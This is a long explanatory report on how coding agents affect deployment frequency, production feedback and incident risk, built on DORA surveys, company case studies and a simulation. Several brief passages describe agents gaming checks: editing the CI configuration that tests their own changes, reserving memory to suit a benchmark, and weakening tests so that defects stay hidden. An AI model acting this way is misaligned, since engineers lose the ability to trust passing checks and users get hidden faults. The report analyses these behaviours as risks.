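# Learning by deploying: faster production feedback and the risk of incidents when engineers work with AI agents

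## How software reaches production and what coding agents change

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and tests, and proposes or makes changes with little step-by-step direction. Engineers using these agents can produce changes faster than anyone can read them. Some want to put small changes quickly into production, the live system that real users and data depend on, because they think only real use shows whether a change works. Others expect a growing amount of code that nobody fully understands to cause severe incidents. An incident is an unplanned event that disrupts or damages a production service or its data, such as a shop being unable to take payments for an hour.

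### From an edit to a release

Suppose a small online shop's checkout page adds the delivery charge twice when a customer corrects the address, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The quickest way is for the agent to edit the files on the live server. *Your Coding Agent Is Not a Deployment Pipeline* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Caimito Agile Life, describes how this could go wrong. The agent updates one part of the application while another part still expects the old format for delivery charges. The home page loads and the basket looks fine, but customers cannot complete an order, and the owner has no ready way to restore the last working version.

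Professional teams put several steps between the edit and the customer. The agent works in a branch, a separate copy of the code in a version-control system that records every edit. It changes a few lines, writes a test that places an order and then corrects the address, and runs the tests. Then it opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that goes through checks and review before it joins the shared code.

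The pull request starts a pipeline, an automated process that builds the application and runs all its tests. Combining everyone's changes often and testing the result is called continuous integration. Some hosting platforms also create a preview, a temporary copy of the site that customers don't use, with its own web address where a reviewer or the agent can try the fix. In review, another engineer traditionally reads the changed lines and approves them or requests changes. After approval, the pull request merges into the main branch, from which the team builds the version that customers use.

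The pipeline now turns the main branch into a numbered package. Caimito Agile Life recommends deploying the same package that passed the tests, unchanged, since a second build can pull in a different component that nobody tested. Deployment means installing the package in production, whether or not any user sees the change yet. Release means exposing the deployed change to users. The two often happen together, but a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new deployment, can separate them. For example, the shop can deploy the fix on Tuesday and turn it on for customers on Wednesday. In a canary release, the shop gives the new checkout to a small share of traffic first and compares it with the old version. If completed orders drop, the team can do a rollback, which returns production to an earlier working version.

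A team practises continuous delivery when it keeps its main branch ready to release at any time, and continuous deployment when it also automatically releases every change that passes the checks.

### Four releases a year or many a day

Suppose two larger retailers find the same bug in the first week of January. One of them releases every quarter, so its fix merges and then waits while other changes accumulate. In March, testers spend three weeks checking all the changes together, and the release goes out on a Saturday night. Its batch size, the number of separate changes in one deployment, is about 300. If the checkout fails on Sunday, any of those changes could be the cause, and the engineer who asked for the delivery fix last thought about it eleven weeks ago.

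The other retailer deploys only the fix, that same afternoon, and knows within an hour or two whether the double charges have stopped. The production feedback loop is the cycle of deploying a change, observing its effects and using the lesson in the next change. It takes this retailer an afternoon and the retailer that deploys quarterly most of a season.

Both infrequent and frequent deployment are still common. DORA, a research programme that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018, studies how organisations deliver software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. About 20% of respondents deployed between once a month and once every six months, and 16% deployed on demand, several times a day. The blogger paddo reports in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that the payments company Stripe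 deployed its payment services 5,978 times in a year, or about 16 times a day.

Frequent deployment is older than coding agents. Gene Kim, who worked on the research that became DORA, recalls in the foreword to its 2025 report that just over a decade earlier, a deployment could involve hundreds of risky manual steps and was so disruptive that teams attempted it only once a year. The 2013 edition of that research found that several deployments a day were feasible, and that reliability seemed to require smaller, more frequent ones. To deploy that often, teams needed automated builds, tests and deployments; telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces that a running system records); and software split into parts that each team could deploy without waiting for the others. Amazon had split one large application into thousands of small services, and in 2015 it made 136,000 deployments a day, more than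 one a second. These practices developed when people wrote the code and at least one person usually understood it.

### How DORA measures delivery

*DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, by DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, defines five measures. The examples below all use one imaginary team that deploys 100 times in a month. The last column gives the most common answer in the 2025 survey.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Most common answer in 2025 |
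|---|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to version control to running it in production | Committed at 10:00, live at 14:00: 4 hours | One day to one week (31.9%) |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period | 100 deployments in 20 working days: 5 a day | Once a month to once a week (31.5%) |
| Recovery time | Time from a failed deployment to restored service | Checkout breaks at 14:00, works at 14:25: 25 minutes | One hour to one day (35.3%) |
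| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that cause a failure needing a fix or a rollback | 4 of 100: 4% | 8–16% (26%) |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow from an incident | 6 of 100: 6% | 8–16% (26.1%) |

DORA measures throughput by lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time, and instability by the change failure rate and the rework rate. In the first study, in 2014, the change failure rate did not move together with the other measures, according to Harvey's *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026). By 2015 the researchers had found that the best performers did well on both speed and stability. In 2023 they narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a change, so a data-centre outage no longer counts. DORA added the rework rate in 2024.

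The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, so customers can experience more failures even when the rate stays the same. If the imaginary team uses agents to double its deployments to 200 a month and still fails on 4% of them, it has eight failures a month instead of four. DORA's five measures do not include the number of failed deployments in a given period, which is called the failure intensity. Agents also make it easy for teams to game a measure, and Harvey warns that managers invite this when they turn the measure into a target, for instance by ordering every application to deploy several times a day.

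The survey answers also give a baseline, showing that failed deployments were already routine before most respondents had used agents. The median respondent reported a change failure rate between 8% and 16%, and 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight.

### What agents change

The most visible effect of coding agents is an increase in the number of code changes. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports 76% more pull requests, the vast majority of them by a developer working with an agent. By October, monthly merged changes had more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Individual changes are also getting larger. *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026), from DX, a company that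 measures developer productivity, reports that AI had written more than half of merged code and that the average pull request had grown from 42 lines to 72. Larger changes work against frequent deployment, which depends on keeping changes small.

It is less clear how much of the extra code reaches customers. CircleCI, which runs pipelines for other firms, can compare activity on feature branches, where work in progress sits, with activity on main branches. In CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the median team's feature-branch activity rose 15% in a year while its main-branch activity fell 7%. In the top tenth of teams, feature-branch activity grew by almost half, but even there main-branch activity stayed flat. In the second quarter of 2026, CircleCI (2026) counted about 1.7 main-branch runs a day for the median team and 15.6 for the top 5%. Bowley points out in *More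 code, less delivery* that a pipeline run is not a deployment, and DX does see deployment frequency rising. Most likely, nearly everyone is writing more code, and a minority of teams ships most of the increase.

Agents also change who reads the code. The analytics firm Faros AI, whose figures paddo cites, found that the number of changes merged without review rose 31.3% in data on 22,000 developers. The figure doesn't show what share of all changes go unreviewed, which could be large or small. Some companies deliberately skip human review for low-risk changes. At a 2026 conference held by the hosting company Vercel, Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which sells a coding agent, said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of their low-risk pull requests. According to Vercel's summary of the talk (2026), a person still reviews a two-line change to authentication, the code that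 checks who a user is.

Software teams merged some code without human review before they used coding agents. Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes over several years, most of them with no human involved, and much of that work came from fixed scripts whose behaviour engineers could predict. Agents now handle changes too intricate for scripts, including a recent three-day move of Spotify's backend services to a new version of Java. Engineers therefore rely more on automated checks, which can miss faults. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer describes an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed every check and then failed in production, affecting users.

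The checks stop many changes. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in public GitHub projects. Projects merged about 72% of them, and about 75% of pipeline runs succeeded. But about 7% of the pull requests changed the pipeline's configuration. An agent with permission to do that can change the checks on its own work, and a reviewer who only looks at whether the checks passed may not notice.

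A person no longer has to start the deployment. Vercel announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. Vercel says an agent there can write a feature, open the pull request, try the result in a preview and ship to production without human intervention. But Vercel creates a preview for every commit, and paddo points out that its total of around six million deployments a day includes previews. An agent that tries a fix eight times before it works may start eight deployments that no customer sees. The figure is therefore good evidence that agents now start many deployments, but weak evidence of how often they change live systems. Vercel also sells hosting for this kind of work, and its customers are probably further along in adopting agents than banks or hospitals.

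Spotify has published a figure for how often production changes. Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*, a transcript of a talk by a Spotify engineer, reports around 4,500 production deployments a day at a company with close to 3,000 engineers. The speaker does not say how many of these are started by people and how many by agents. Companies publish figures on how often agents deploy and how often production changes, but rarely one figure that covers both.

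### The dispute in four questions

Whether teams should use agents to release faster depends on four questions that an engineer can answer independently. For example, an engineer may accept that teams learn things in production that no test can show them, and still refuse fast releases for a system where one bad change could erase the customer database.

1. Does production teach what testing cannot? Charity Majors, a co-founder of the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, argues that it does and that teams should therefore shorten the loop. If good tests could reveal nearly everything, early release would gain a team little except exposure to failure.
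2. Do small releases lower risk? Harvey recommends making each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to reason about and to recover from. Yet a team that splits its work into more deployments also gives itself more occasions to fail.
3. Do agents raise the risk? DORA's 2025 survey linked AI use to higher throughput and also to more instability, but most of its respondents had not yet used agents.
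4. Can teams contain the harm? That depends on observability, the ability to find out from a system's recorded data what it is doing and why, and on guardrails, the technical or procedural limits on what a change or an agent can do in production. Both serve to shrink the blast radius, the share of users, data or systems that one failure can reach.

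## What production shows that testing cannot

The retailer that deployed its delivery fix the same afternoon soon knew whether the double charges had stopped. Charity Majors argues that engineers can learn this only from production, however good their tests are. She makes the case in *Production Is Where the Rigor Goes* and *You Had One Job*, two essays for her company, Honeycomb, and made an earlier version of it in Increment's *I test in prod* (2019). Her argument has four steps.

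1. Tests only confirm what their authors thought to check. A developer whose tests pass has learned that the tests pass.
2. Production differs from every test setting. Majors lists more than twenty sources of difference, including unreliable networks, other programs competing for the same hardware, customers' apps that retry failed requests, and the time of day.
3. Extra testing soon brings diminishing returns.
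4. The most useful knowledge therefore comes after deployment, provided someone observes what happens. A team that deploys without observing leaves the production feedback loop open, Majors argues, and learns nothing.

Honeycomb sells observability tools, so it gains customers when engineers accept the fourth step.

Developers learn of a problem when a test fails, often before a customer notices it, so Majors overstates her case when she writes that they learn nothing new by running tests. But she is right that a passing test gives them no information about a case that nobody considered.

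An upgrade of Honeycomb's own servers in May 2019 illustrates the second step. Engineers tested the new operating system version and ran it in staging, a copy of production for testing, before using it in production. The upgrade had problems in production because scheduled jobs started on the hour while new servers were still setting themselves up. The team had only tested the setup during 50 of the 60 minutes of each hour. They could easily have written a test for the other ten minutes, but they didn't know that those minutes mattered.

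The third step has the least evidence. In 2019 Majors wrote that teams catch 80% of bugs with 20% of the effort, but she gave no data. The returns on testing also depend on how much effort a test takes, and agents have made tests much easier to write.

### Code, system and users

Engineers can use a release to answer three questions, and testing helps much more with some than with others. Suppose the small online shop adds an express-delivery option to its checkout.

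| Question | Example | What the shop can learn before release | Time to learn in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code work? | Does express delivery add the right charge? | Most of it | Minutes or hours |
| How does the system behave? | Does the checkout stay fast when the courier's server slows down on a busy Friday? | Some of it, with simulated faults or copied traffic | Hours, or until the next busy Friday |
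| Do users want it? | Do customers choose express delivery, or does the extra choice make some of them give up? | Very little | Weeks or months |

The speed of deployment matters most for the first question, whether the code works. In *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?*, Rydberg writes that errors in code usually surface within hours, but the effect of a feature that drives customers away can take weeks or months to show up, and only if someone measures it. Rydberg is a general manager at Spotify, which sells its experimentation platform, Confidence, to other companies. If the shop deploys five changes a day, it can learn five times a day whether its code works, but it can't learn what its customers want that quickly.

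### How often experiments fail

Companies run controlled experiments to find out what users want. They give a new version to a random group of users, leave the others on the old one and compare the two groups. Spotify requires every experiment to track guardrail metrics, measures such as app stability that must not get worse while a team tries to improve something else.

Rydberg (2026) reports in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments. All the features in these experiments had already passed internal review. This is good evidence for Majors's view, at least about what users want, because people who knew the product well had approved each feature and real use still changed the decision on many of them.

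The meaning of the 42% is less clear, because Rydberg defines it in two ways. He first defines it as the share of experiments that Spotify rolled back after a guardrail metric got worse, and later as the share that either failed to improve their target or made something else worse. The first definition fits Spotify's other figures better. In *Beyond Winning*, Spotify reports that about 12% of its experiments win, meaning that they improve a key measure without making any other worse, and that about 64% give a result that a team can use for a decision. If 12% win and guardrail metrics stop 42%, the rest of that 64%, about 10% of all experiments, would be those that reliably found no effect. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different dates and partly different teams.

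The 42% is not the share of ideas that users dislike. Many Spotify experiments cover system updates that engineers never meant users to notice, and these can only do harm or make no difference. Spotify also counts a restarted experiment as a new one when calculating the 64%, and it may do the same for the 42%. The 42% is also not a change failure rate, because in some cases Rydberg describes, the feature worked as its developers intended but drew users away from another part of the app and left them less satisfied overall.

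The remaining 36% of experiments gave Spotify no usable result, because the setup was faulty, there was too little data or someone stopped the test early. The share of experiments with a usable result ranged from 16% to 76% across teams. A small shop has a much harder problem than Spotify, which had almost 700 million users at the time. Suppose 500 customers a week reach the shop's checkout and 60% of them complete their order. By a standard rule of thumb, the shop would need about 9,600 customers in each group to detect a drop to 58%, which would take about nine months. It could detect a drop to 50% in under two weeks. Most small companies can therefore detect a disaster quickly in production, but they can't determine whether a modest change helped.

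Large companies also run short of users to test on. Rydberg quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who said in 2025 that Meta could no longer test everything it wanted to, even with three and a half billion users. Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, but it deploys so often that only about one deployment in a hundred can have its own experiment. Many of the other deployments are maintenance that doesn't need an experiment. But if agents multiply the number of new features, teams will release more of them without measuring whether users are better off.

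A company can also run the experiments and ignore the results. GrowthBook, which makes experimentation software, recounts how Microsoft assigned about 100 engineers to build a third pane for the search page of its search engine, Bing. Experiments failed to show any benefit, but Microsoft released the pane to everyone for strategic reasons. It withdrew the pane a year later, after many more experiments had failed to show one.

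### Should every change go straight to production?

Vikram Sreekanti goes further than Majors, arguing in *The future of software is production* that engineers should ship every piece of code directly into production. His company, RunLLM, sells an AI system that investigates incidents. He describes an agent that wrote 670 lines for a new feature in under five minutes. Just setting up a realistic test took him longer, and the test covered only the ordinary case.

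He gives three reasons. Competitors who tolerate more uncertainty will overtake a team that waits for several rounds of review. Tests are becoming less useful, because customers who can type anything into a product will use it in ways that no tester imagined. And agents speed up recovery, since they can fix a fault as quickly as they wrote the feature.

An internal dashboard suits this approach well. Suppose an agent adds a column of late orders to a page that five warehouse staff use, and the column wrongly counts weekends. Someone notices on Monday, and the agent corrects it in ten minutes. The mistake didn't change any orders, and a week of testing would have taken more effort than fixing it. The staff may also say that they would rather see late orders by courier, which no test could have revealed. But if the new column searches the live order database so heavily that the checkout slows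 down, the fault in an internal tool affects customers.

A payment ledger, the record of every sum a company takes in and pays out, is a different case. Suppose the company handles 20,000 payments an hour, and the bank replies late to one in 200. An agent's new code treats each late reply as a failure and sends the payment again, double-charging 100 customers an hour. If an accountant finds the error after eight hours, 800 customers have paid twice. The agent can fix the code in minutes, but neither the fix nor a rollback returns the money. Sreekanti's argument about fast recovery fails for the ledger because sending money is irreversible.

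His argument about unpredictable users is also weaker for a ledger, because engineers can write down most of its rules in advance, such as recording each payment once and making the debits equal the credits. They can discover some of the problems they didn't foresee, such as a bank that replies late, without moving money, by running the new code alongside the old code on copies of real payments and comparing the results.

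Sreekanti's own conditions exclude much of the danger. He wants code to pass basic functional tests first and to break nothing catastrophically, and he expects people to keep reviewing critical components. His rule therefore covers the dashboard but not the ledger. Majors made a similar distinction in 2019, when she wrote that engineers tolerate the least risk close to stored data, especially user and billing data.

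### Slow and noisy feedback

Majors's fourth step also assumes that engineers can interpret what they see in production. Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, doubts that this is easy. He mainly wants to explain why AI models write code better than they run live systems, but his reasons apply to human engineers too.

A test suite returns a pass or a fail within seconds and costs almost nothing to run, so AI developers could train models on huge numbers of coding attempts without a person judging each one. Production has no equivalent pass or fail, because a change can make a service faster but also more expensive. The evidence is slow and probabilistic, and often comes only from an incident. A deployment that is right on a quiet day can be catastrophic while part of the system is down. The results are also unlabeled. If the shop completes 2% fewer orders after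 a Friday release, the cause may be the release, a holiday weekend or a rival's sale.

In Beckett's example, engineers learned from production through a 2017 outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. An operator following a standard procedure to remove a few servers mistyped one input and removed far more than intended. Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers and took hours to restart. The procedure looked sound as written, but its safety depended on the live state of the system, which nobody had fully recorded.

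Beckett thinks canary releases are a partial answer because they give engineers something close to a pass or a fail. He supports Majors on another point, because he thinks copying a large system's real traffic, dependencies and partial failures into a simulation would be enormously expensive. If he is right, teams do have to learn about the system in production, but more slowly and with more doubt than the simple loop of deploying, observing and learning suggests.

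### How much simulation can find first

Engineers at Datadog, which also sells observability tools, have built two systems that suggest simulation can do more than Beckett expects. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how agents wrote the code and people concentrated on the automated checks around it.

The first system, redis-rust, imitates Redis, a widely used database that keeps its data in memory. An agent produced a working version within hours. It passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. The engineers then added checks one layer at a time, each in response to faults that the previous layer had missed:

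- A very simple second copy of the database ran next to the real one and compared every answer. This caught basic errors but missed those that depend on timing.
- Deterministic simulation ran the code with an artificial clock and injected faults at chosen moments. One number, the seed, fixes the whole sequence of events, so the agent could replay any failure exactly.
- Formal specifications and limited mathematical proofs covered the rules for keeping several copies of the data consistent.
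- Redis's official compatibility tests checked the commands that the agent had implemented.

Finally, the team copied the requests going to an ordinary Redis cluster in staging and sent them to redis-rust too. Redis-rust was about as fast as Redis but used eight times as much memory, partly because the agent had reserved memory to suit a benchmark. Given the measurements, the agent cut memory use by 87%, which would bring it close to Redis's. The earlier checks had missed the problem, as Majors would predict, but the team found it with copied requests, without exposing any customer to the new system.

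The second system, Helix, does the same job as Kafka, software that passes streams of messages between programs. Before the agents wrote code, the engineers set out its invariants, the conditions that must always hold. One is that a program must be able to read every message whose receipt Helix has confirmed. Each simulation took about five seconds. The team began with 500 seeds for each component and later ran 10 million across all components.

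Simulation is a faster and safer way than production to find rare, destructive faults. The simulations found that Helix's code cleared part of a log from memory before saving that part to disk. When the simulated disk failed between the two steps, the code never retried the save, and the messages were lost. In production, the same loss would need a disk to fail at exactly that moment, so a team could run the code for months before discovering the fault by losing real messages.

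In staging, Helix handled about 10,000 messages a second and took an average of 22 milliseconds to accept one, compared with 116 for the Kafka cluster it replaced. Neither Helix nor redis-rust ran in production, so the project provides no evidence of what production would have added. Both imitate systems whose correct behaviour other engineers had already defined, and Datadog had run Kafka for more than a decade. A team with a new product rarely has an existing system to check against. Working out the rules also takes effort, and Keles and colleagues estimate that the thinking took two to three times as much effort as writing the code.

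They also accept that the rules can be incomplete, and that the checks then give engineers confidence in wrong behaviour. Their remedy is to correct the rules with telemetry from production. The two projects weaken Majors's third step, since heavy testing still found serious faults long after the ordinary tests had passed, but they don't address what users want.

### The Thoughtworks retreats and Majors's reply

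Many experienced engineers first looked for safety in the work before deployment. In early February 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks and the software author Martin Fowler hosted an invite-only meeting in Utah. Thoughtworks' *The future of software development retreat* describes it as a gathering of practitioners, researchers and leaders. The participants spent the most time discussing where the careful work goes if agents write the code.

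The meeting's summary, *The future of software engineering* (2026), lists five answers: reviewing specifications, writing better tests, using programming languages that rule out certain errors, matching checks to the risk of each piece of code, and finding new ways for people to keep understanding the system. Participants were especially keen on writing tests before code. If an agent misunderstands how delivery charges work and writes the code first, it may then write a test that confirms its mistake. If the test already exists, its code has to pass it.

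But a person who writes the test first can misunderstand delivery charges too. Majors welcomed all five answers but objected that production was missing from the list. The summary mentions observability only in a passage on repairing incidents, which she compared to checking a bank account only when a shop declines the card. She thinks engineers should look at production after every change, even those that seem to have gone well, because that is where they learn how people use what they built.

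Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, largely agrees. He writes that tests cover the paths developers know about, while watching real use can reveal needs that never came up in interviews. He expects this to matter more when people no longer read every line of code. He also quotes David Poll, who for five and a half years ran the council that reviewed programming interfaces at Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. The council's most useful comments were about design, for example that a new interface contradicted what the company had released a quarter earlier. Poll objects that observability can't supply this judgement, because a system can work perfectly and still be the wrong thing to have built. An experiment might eventually show that developers avoid the new interface, but by then some will have built products on it.

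By the second retreat, held in Switzerland in June, the recommended checks included production data. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) recommends three layers of checks for replacing an old system: tests that capture what the old system does, mathematical analysis of the code, and a final comparison against production data. Participants also wanted teams to base an agent's freedom on the risk of the work, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much a failure could affect.

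Majors has also narrowed her claim. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, she concedes that teams who ship code faster than engineers can read it use up trust that took years to build, and that their systems become less reliable. Some readers thought she was recommending that teams drop code review and push unread code into production. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) answered that she recommends neither. Honeycomb's *How I Came to Embrace the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026) describes a team at her company that faced an endless stream of AI-generated code to review and decided to accept review as a bottleneck rather than try to reduce it.

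## Whether small, frequent releases reduce risk

Harvey, who recommends small changes, writes that speed and stability are not tradeoffs. Whether he is right depends partly on whether a team measures stability by the share of its deployments that fail or by the number of failures its users experience.

### One deployment or a hundred

Suppose a team has finished 100 changes. Each has a 2% chance of containing a defect that makes its deployment fail, and the chances are independent, so a defect in one change makes a defect in another neither more nor less likely. If the team deploys everything together, the deployment succeeds only when all 100 changes are sound. The probability of failure is

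1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If the team deploys each change separately, 2% of the deployments fail. The team puts the same code into production under both plans, with an expected 100 × 0.02 = 2 defects.

| Changes per deployment | Deployments | Change failure rate | Expected failed deployments | Expected defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 87% | 0.87 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 18% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 2% | 2 | 2 |

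The change failure rate drops from 87% to 2%, although the code is no better. The expected number of failed deployments rises, because defects that would have shipped together in one failed deployment now cause separate failures.

### What small deployments improve

Small deployments make each failure easier to deal with. When a deployment of one change fails, the team knows which change to examine. With 100 changes, an engineer can find the faulty one in about seven rounds of testing by repeatedly halving the set of possible causes. This works if a test reproduces the fault and only one change is to blame, but in this example there is a 60% chance of at least two defects.

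Rolling back a small release is also less disruptive. Rolling back the large deployment removes about 98 good changes along with the bad ones, and customers may be waiting for some of them. The team may therefore try to repair the fault while it is live, which usually takes longer. Suppose a team needs 25 minutes to roll back a single change and four hours to find and fix a fault among 100 changes. Two small failures would then affect users for 50 minutes in total, compared with four hours for the one large failure.

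The currency-trading company OANDA could compare the two approaches on the same software because it deployed continuously for its own customers, while several large banks that ran its trading system did not allow continuous updates. Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016) report in *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* that each deployment to a bank contained thousands of changes and needed much more testing. Failures were significantly harder to trace, and the developers who had to fix them had moved on to software several generations newer. This account comes from people who had worked with both systems and does not count the hours lost, but it matches what one would expect from the arithmetic.

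The advantage shrinks when a defect takes a long time to appear. If a team deploys five times each working day and notices a fault after three weeks, it has made 75 deployments since then and has to search through them much as it would search through one large release. Some harm never appears as a failed deployment. Savor and colleagues give the example of updates that each use an extra 0.05% of processor capacity, an increase any developer would accept. At 100 updates a week, these increases add up to 260% in a year.

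### More changes at the same failure rate

Now suppose coding agents triple the team's output to 300 changes a month, with the same 2% chance of a defect in each. The team still deploys them one at a time, so its change failure rate stays at 2%, but failed deployments rise from two a month to six. At 25 minutes each, users lose 150 minutes a month instead of 50. To get back to 50, the team would have to cut the defect chance to about 0.7% or the recovery time to about eight minutes.

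Small deployments are still the better way to ship 300 changes, since a single deployment of all 300 would almost certainly fail and would contain six defects. The added risk comes from shipping 300 changes instead of 100.

### A simulation of AI in the delivery pipeline

Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated how AI affects these measures. DevOps is the practice of combining software development with running the software. The results below come from a computer model, not from real teams.

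The model simulates a team of eight developers for one year. Each change has a length, a writing time and a random number of defects that tends to grow with its length. Reviewers check changes in the order they arrive and find some of the defects, but a smaller share in longer changes. Automated tests find more. The remaining changes wait for the next scheduled deployment, which includes every change that is ready. A defect that reviewers and tests miss has a 30% chance of causing an immediate failure. Otherwise it stays hidden and may surface later as a bug that needs an unplanned fix. Diagnosing a failure takes 10% longer for each additional change in the deployment.

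Alenezi modeled two hypothetical teams. The weaker team has two reviewers and tests that catch 55% of the defects reaching them, and it deploys every 16 working hours. The stronger team has four reviewers and tests that catch 85%. It also writes smaller changes and deploys every two hours.

He also separated two uses of AI that surveys usually combine. The first is AI-written code, which in the model takes 40% less time to write but produces changes that are 50% longer and have 35% more defects per line. The second is pipeline agents, which write tests, repair failing builds, shorten the wait between deployments, and help with diagnosis and rollback. In the table, AI writes three quarters of the changes, pipeline agents work at three quarters of their full effect, or both.

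| Team and use of AI | Deployments a week | Change failure rate | Failed deployments a week | Recovery time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker team, no AI | 3.6 | 23.5% | 0.85 | 8.9 |
| AI-written code | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.64 | 12.9 |
| Pipeline agents | 4.8 | 16.7% | 0.81 | 5.6 |
| Both | 6.2 | 28.9% | 1.78 | 7.7 |
| Stronger team, no AI | 17.8 | 1.8% | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| AI-written code | 19.5 | 3.2% | 0.63 | 2.8 |
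| Pipeline agents | 23.3 | 1.7% | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Both | 27.4 | 3.1% | 0.84 | 2.0 |

With pipeline agents, the weaker team's average deployment shrinks from 10.7 changes to 6.7, and its change failure rate falls by 29%. But its failure intensity falls by only 5%, from 0.85 failed deployments a week to 0.81. Most of the drop in the change failure rate comes from spreading nearly the same number of failures over more deployments.

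In the stronger team, pipeline agents leave the change failure rate almost unchanged, while failed deployments rise by about a third. This result depends on Alenezi's assumption that agents repairing failing builds hide the defect in 15% of cases instead of fixing it, for example by weakening the test that found it. Good tests find more defects, so agents hide more of them. When Alenezi varied the 15% figure, pipeline agents almost always lowered the stronger team's change failure rate if they hid fewer than 5% of defects, and almost never did if they hid 20% or more.

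Deployment frequency can also be misleading. With AI-written code alone, the weaker team's deployments rise from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but the whole increase is unplanned fixes, and planned deployments stay at 2.5 a week.

Alenezi then asked which of the stronger team's practices would reduce the failures that AI adds. With both uses of AI (and pipeline agents at half effect), the weaker team has 0.90 more failed deployments a week. Keeping changes small lowers that increase by 0.33, and better tests lower it by 0.32. Frequent deployment, quick detection and easy rollback, which the model treats as one package, raise it by 0.22, although they greatly reduce the share of deployments that fail. In the model, smaller changes therefore prevent failures, while deploying more often mainly makes each failure smaller and shorter.

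The model's results are more believable for the direction of effects than for their size. Nobody has directly measured the model's AI inputs, so Alenezi tried 600 combinations of values across wide ranges, and AI-written code raised the change failure rate in about 97% of them. Some of that increase comes from faster writing, which puts more changes into each scheduled deployment. When Alenezi held the number of changes fixed, failed deployments still rose by 57% in the weaker team and 42% in the stronger one. But the model leaves out canary releases, feature flags and faults that spread from one service to another, and it treats changes as independent.

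### What teams found before coding agents

The belief that speed and stability go together comes largely from DORA's surveys. In its 2025 survey, DORA sorted respondents into seven team profiles. Two of these, with about 40% of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability, and DORA cites them as evidence that the tradeoff between speed and stability is a myth. Another 15% belonged to a profile that was stable but slow, so stability doesn't require speed. DORA also cites a profile with 7% of respondents as a warning about speed without stability, but it describes those teams as having low throughput.

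These surveys show that a team can be both fast and stable, but they are weaker evidence that releasing more often makes a team more stable. Teams with good automated tests can deploy often and also have fewer failures, so the tests could explain both. Because DORA's measures of instability are rates per deployment, a team can also look more stable by splitting the same changes into more deployments.

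Savor and colleagues studied Facebook from 2008 to 2014, using more than a million code submissions and counting failures directly from an internal database of over 4,750, which employees had graded by severity. In that time the number of developers grew 20-fold and the code 50-fold. Critical failures stayed almost constant as deployments increased. In their trend lines, 10,000 more deployments a month corresponded to about four more critical failures, 13 more of medium severity and 61 more minor ones.

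This is the best evidence that severe failures need not rise in proportion to deployments. But Facebook deployed more because it hired more people. The amount of code each developer shipped stayed roughly constant, at about 3.5 updates a week, and developers tested their own changes and were on call when those changes failed. A team that triples its output with agents has the same number of people to handle three times as many changes. Facebook also assigned about 5% of its engineers to the tools that made this possible, and OANDA 15%. Quality still slipped at times. Urgent fixes increased when Facebook's output surged in 2009 and early 2010, and the later effort to improve quality slowed development somewhat.

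The study has less evidence on failures at OANDA because the company kept no failure database. The researchers assumed that a second deployment within 48 hours meant the first had failed critically. They describe one failure that cost OANDA a significant amount of money within seconds, too quickly for easy rollback to help much. The automated tests had caught the bug, but people ignored the warning because the tests had raised so many false alarms.

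Facebook later moved further towards small releases. It says that by 2016 its weekly release sometimes held as many as 10,000 changes, and that it switched its website to near-continuous release that April because coordinating releases that large by hand was unsustainable.

Mozilla's Firefox browser allows a before-and-after comparison because it switched in 2011 from major releases about a year apart to one every six weeks. Mozilla said in *Rapidity* (2011) that small, frequent releases improve quality. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) tested this claim in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, using crash reports from 2010 and 2011. To adjust for how long each version was current, they counted the bugs that users' crashes revealed per day, which is closer to failure intensity than to a change failure rate.

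Researchers found no significant difference in bugs per day or daily crashes between Firefox's old and new release schedules. Developers fixed bugs faster under the new schedule, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but fixed a smaller share of them. Almost every version on the old schedule had at least half its reported bugs fixed, but no version on the new one did. A Mozilla engineer explained that the harder bugs now moved to later releases. When the newer versions crashed, they typically did so after about 6 minutes of use instead of 11, though another engineer thought unrelated changes to Firefox were partly responsible.

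Frequent releases neither improved Firefox's quality, as Mozilla had hoped, nor clearly harmed it. This result doesn't apply well to a team that deploys an agent's work the same afternoon, because each Firefox version spent at least 18 weeks in development and testing, even though a new one came out every six weeks. Each version also went to about 100,000 early users, then a million, then ten million before its full release. Frequent releases also don't guarantee that a particular fix reaches users quickly. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay of Fixed Issues* (2017) reports that 98% of the finished fixes and features in rapid-release Firefox missed at least one release before users received them.

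### Coding-agent tools that release almost daily

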